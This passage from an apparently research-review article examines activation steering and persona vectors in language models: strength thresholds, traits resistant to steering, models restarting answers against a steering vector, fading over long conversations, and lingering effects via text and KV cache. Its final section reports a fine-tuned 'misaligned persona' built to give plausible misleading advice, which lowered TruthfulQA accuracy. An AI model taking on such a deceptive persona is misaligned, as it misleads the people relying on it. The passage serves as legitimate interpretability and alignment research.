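In Liu's tests, simple switches such as turning addition into multiplication happened at a cosine of about 0.3. Qwen and Llama models had a wide range of usable strengths above that, since their output collapsed into repetition or scrambled text only when the push was 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the stream, a cosine of roughly 0.81 to 0.86. Gemma models had almost no usable range, since they collapsed when the push was only 0.31 times as long as the stream, a cosine of about 0.3. These thresholds won't carry over exactly to persona vectors, which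 aren't single neurons and may not be perpendicular to the stream. But the account suggests why raw strengths are hard to compare across models. Maiya and colleagues needed strengths of 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma to get similar-looking answers.

Izawa and colleagues suspect that coherence also drops because steering the residual stream amplifies noise unrelated to the persona. If so, better vectors might tolerate stronger steering. Bas and Novak found some sign of this with a vegan persona. A vector built from more examples kept improving the trait score at strengths where one built from fewer examples had already peaked. But the distance between the two sets of activations did not predict how well a vector worked (correlation −0.05).

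Some traits hardly respond at any strength. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* divides its 53 traits into three groups by their scores out of 100:

| Group | Score without steering | Gain from steering | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural to the model | At least 70 | At most 10 | 24 traits | 29 traits |
| Steerable | Below 70 | At least 10 | 28 traits | 18 traits |
| Resistant | Below 70 | At most 10, or no usable vector | 1 trait | 6 traits |

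The gain compares no steering with the highest strength tested, 2.5. Given the inverted U, a trait that peaked at an intermediate strength and then collapsed could be classed as resistant.

The division also matters when testing whether a steered trait holds up under pressure. If the unsteered model already has the trait, telling the steered model to respond naturally shouldn't remove it, so the trait's survival isn't evidence about steering. A fair test needs traits that the unsteered model lacks.

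### Models that correct themselves

Pressure can also come from the model's own answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models toward concepts unrelated to the question. For example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it toward body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, even though the vector was still on. The second attempt was much better but included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

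Such recoveries are rare. The 70-billion-parameter model restarted openly in 7.4 percent of steered answers, and in 3.8 percent the restart improved the answer. Four smaller models did this less than 1 percent of the time. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. Telling the large model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised the rate of successful recoveries to 14.8 percent.

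Reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart its answer, so a restart doesn't show that the model senses the vector. McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of steered answers to the same model with no steering, and it restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model. Steering made restarts both less frequent and less effective. About 95 percent of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's.

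The steered model's recovery after a restart is harder to explain. Its continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no opening text and 30.4 after an on-topic passage written by the unsteered model, so relevant text does help it stay on topic. But the text that followed its own restarts scored 54.5. The words of the correction may provide a stronger context than an ordinary passage, or the act of correcting may engage some other mechanism. Switching off 26 components that are active around these episodes cut restarts by a quarter, while switching off random components did not.

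None of this shows that models resist steered traits. An answer about body positions is plainly wrong for a question about probability, and the model can detect the error from the text. A cautious answer to a question about investments still answers the question, so there is much less for the model to detect as a mistake.

### Over a long conversation

Steering can become less effective over a long conversation, even though the vector is applied with the same strength at every token. Prompted personas also tend to fade. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B toward five concepts over 20 turns and counted the replies that were both fluent and on the concept. With ordinary mean-difference steering, the share fell from 36 to 10 percent because the model got stuck repeating itself. With a system prompt, it fell only from 91 to 71 percent. The paper's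 own steering method did better than the prompt by the twentieth turn.

A likely reason for the loops is that steering accumulates across tokens. The model computes keys and values from its activations at each token and stores them in the KV cache, which later tokens read. A late token therefore receives the steering vector directly and is also affected by it through the cached keys and values of many earlier tokens. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes this build-up and avoids it by editing the cached values once, after the prompt. If steering accumulates this way, a long conversation moves the model toward the far side of the inverted U even at a fixed steering strength.

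Lighter steering seems to avoid the problem. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model away from expressing doubt, but only at paragraph breaks, which make up 3 to 5 percent of tokens. Among the sixth to tenth paragraphs of each answer, steering cut the share that opened with doubt from 41.8 percent to 0.4 percent. The effect did not fade later in the answers, and repetition fell.

How fast a prompt's effect fades depends on the setup. In *DIAL* (2026), a concept requested only in the first turn had almost disappeared by the tenth, with scores of 0.14 to 0.20 compared with 0.16 for no steering. The effect of the earlier experiment's system prompt lasted far better, perhaps because a system prompt applies to the whole conversation, while a request in the first message may seem to apply only to that message. *DIAL*'s method of steering every token carried over better to later turns.

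These experiments track topics and turns of phrase. A vector that keeps a model talking about a concept for 20 turns passes the weaker half of the persistence test, which requires only that the words recur. That result doesn't show whether a caution vector would keep a model from gambling for 20 turns.

### After the vector is gone

Experiments have separated the effects of the two things that remain once the vector is gone, the steered text and the KV cache.

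Liu switched steering off partway through an answer for two harmless behaviors. Steering one neuron made a model multiply when it should have added, and this stopped when the steering did. Steering another made a model answer in Chinese instead of English, and the model continued in Chinese after steering stopped. Liu traced the difference to the text already generated, since a partly written Chinese answer is enough to explain why the model continued in Chinese without steering.

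Earlier text in a conversation can keep influencing a model even without steering. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) had users press a wrong answer over several turns, then told the models to answer factually. Its measure of leftover influence averaged 0.303, compared with −0.007 after a neutral conversation of the same length. A steered persona could persist in the same way after steering stops, with the model continuing in the manner of its earlier replies.

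A brief intervention can also change what a model does after the intervention ends. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a model to write down the state of a puzzle after every move. They then altered its internal record of one state, once, without changing the written text. In one version of the puzzle, the model followed the altered state at each of the next three steps in about 86 percent of cases, because each state it wrote became the starting point for the next. A model steered toward risk for a single turn might likewise place a large bet and then play sensibly from a dangerous position. Someone who looked only at the later turns could mistake the effects of that bet for a lasting taste for risk.

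The evidence on stored activations is more mixed. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) began with a conversation that had gradually led Qwen3-32B to speak as a conscious being. They kept the text the same but shifted the KV cache entries for the model's own past turns toward the ordinary assistant. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original cache and a "language model" every time with the edited one. On 12 other questions, the edit lowered a judge's rating of the conscious persona from 5.5 to 2.1 on a 0-to-9 scale.

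The researchers call this preliminary, and it concerns self-description in one conversation. But Berg and Kaiser's second zone experiment showed that stored activations can also change a choice.

*VERS*, by contrast, found that states edited at paragraph breaks had very little effect on later tokens once they were only in the cache. The results may differ because Beckmann and Butlin edited much more. They altered every token the model had written, across 16 layers, while *VERS* altered a few percent of tokens. Ordinary persona steering also acts on every token, so its effects are more likely to last after steering stops.

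Researchers could measure how much of a lingering trait comes from the words alone by giving the steered text to a fresh run of the model, as McKenzie and colleagues did.

Even within a single token, some steering effects depend on the vector remaining present. Shih and colleagues added vectors for word tasks, such as translating into Spanish, at one layer and subtracted them at a later one. The effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. This suggests that, for these tasks, the layers in between had not turned the vector into anything that could produce the effect without it. A trait vector might behave differently, since it is supposed to change how the model chooses between options, and the same subtraction would be an easy way to check.

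### Personas stored in the weights

Earlier text in a conversation can pull a model away from even a fine-tuned persona. To test this, Maiya and colleagues had the original model answer a question in its usual manner, then prompted a fine-tuned version with "Tell me more". The table shows how well the classifier recognized the persona in the follow-up, where 1 is perfect.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
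|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After distillation alone, the model often reverted to the ordinary assistant persona after one bland answer. Training it on its own self-descriptions largely fixed this. The researchers did not test the steered models this way, so the results don't show whether steering or training holds up better.

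Training a control into the weights doesn't make it last if the control still depends on the prompt. *DIAL* also trained a LoRA that takes the desired concept from a line in the user's message. When that line appeared only in the first turn, the model stopped expressing the concept from the second turn on, even after training on longer conversations.

The contrast with steering is also partly a matter of habit, because people describe fine-tuned personas as permanent when they normally leave the LoRA in place, and they could leave a steering vector in place too. A LoRA is a separate set of numbers added to the original weights, so people can also scale it down or remove it halfway through a conversation. After removal, only the text and the cache could still carry the persona's influence, as when a steering vector has just been switched off.

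Exam results give a better reason to credit the trained personas with depth. Maiya and colleagues gave some of their trained models standard exams to check for damage. They scored the exams from the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers, so trait words could not raise the scores. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the misaligned persona lowered accuracy from 46 to 34 percent in Llama, from 55 to 36 percent in Qwen and from 44 to 36 percent in Gemma. The loving persona lowered Qwen's score by 7 points but barely changed Llama's and raised Gemma's. The misaligned persona's list of statements describes giving plausible advice that misleads people, and picking false answers on an exam fits that description. But the persona's training data also contained subtly wrong answers, so the models may have learned some falsehoods instead of a willingness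 to mislead.
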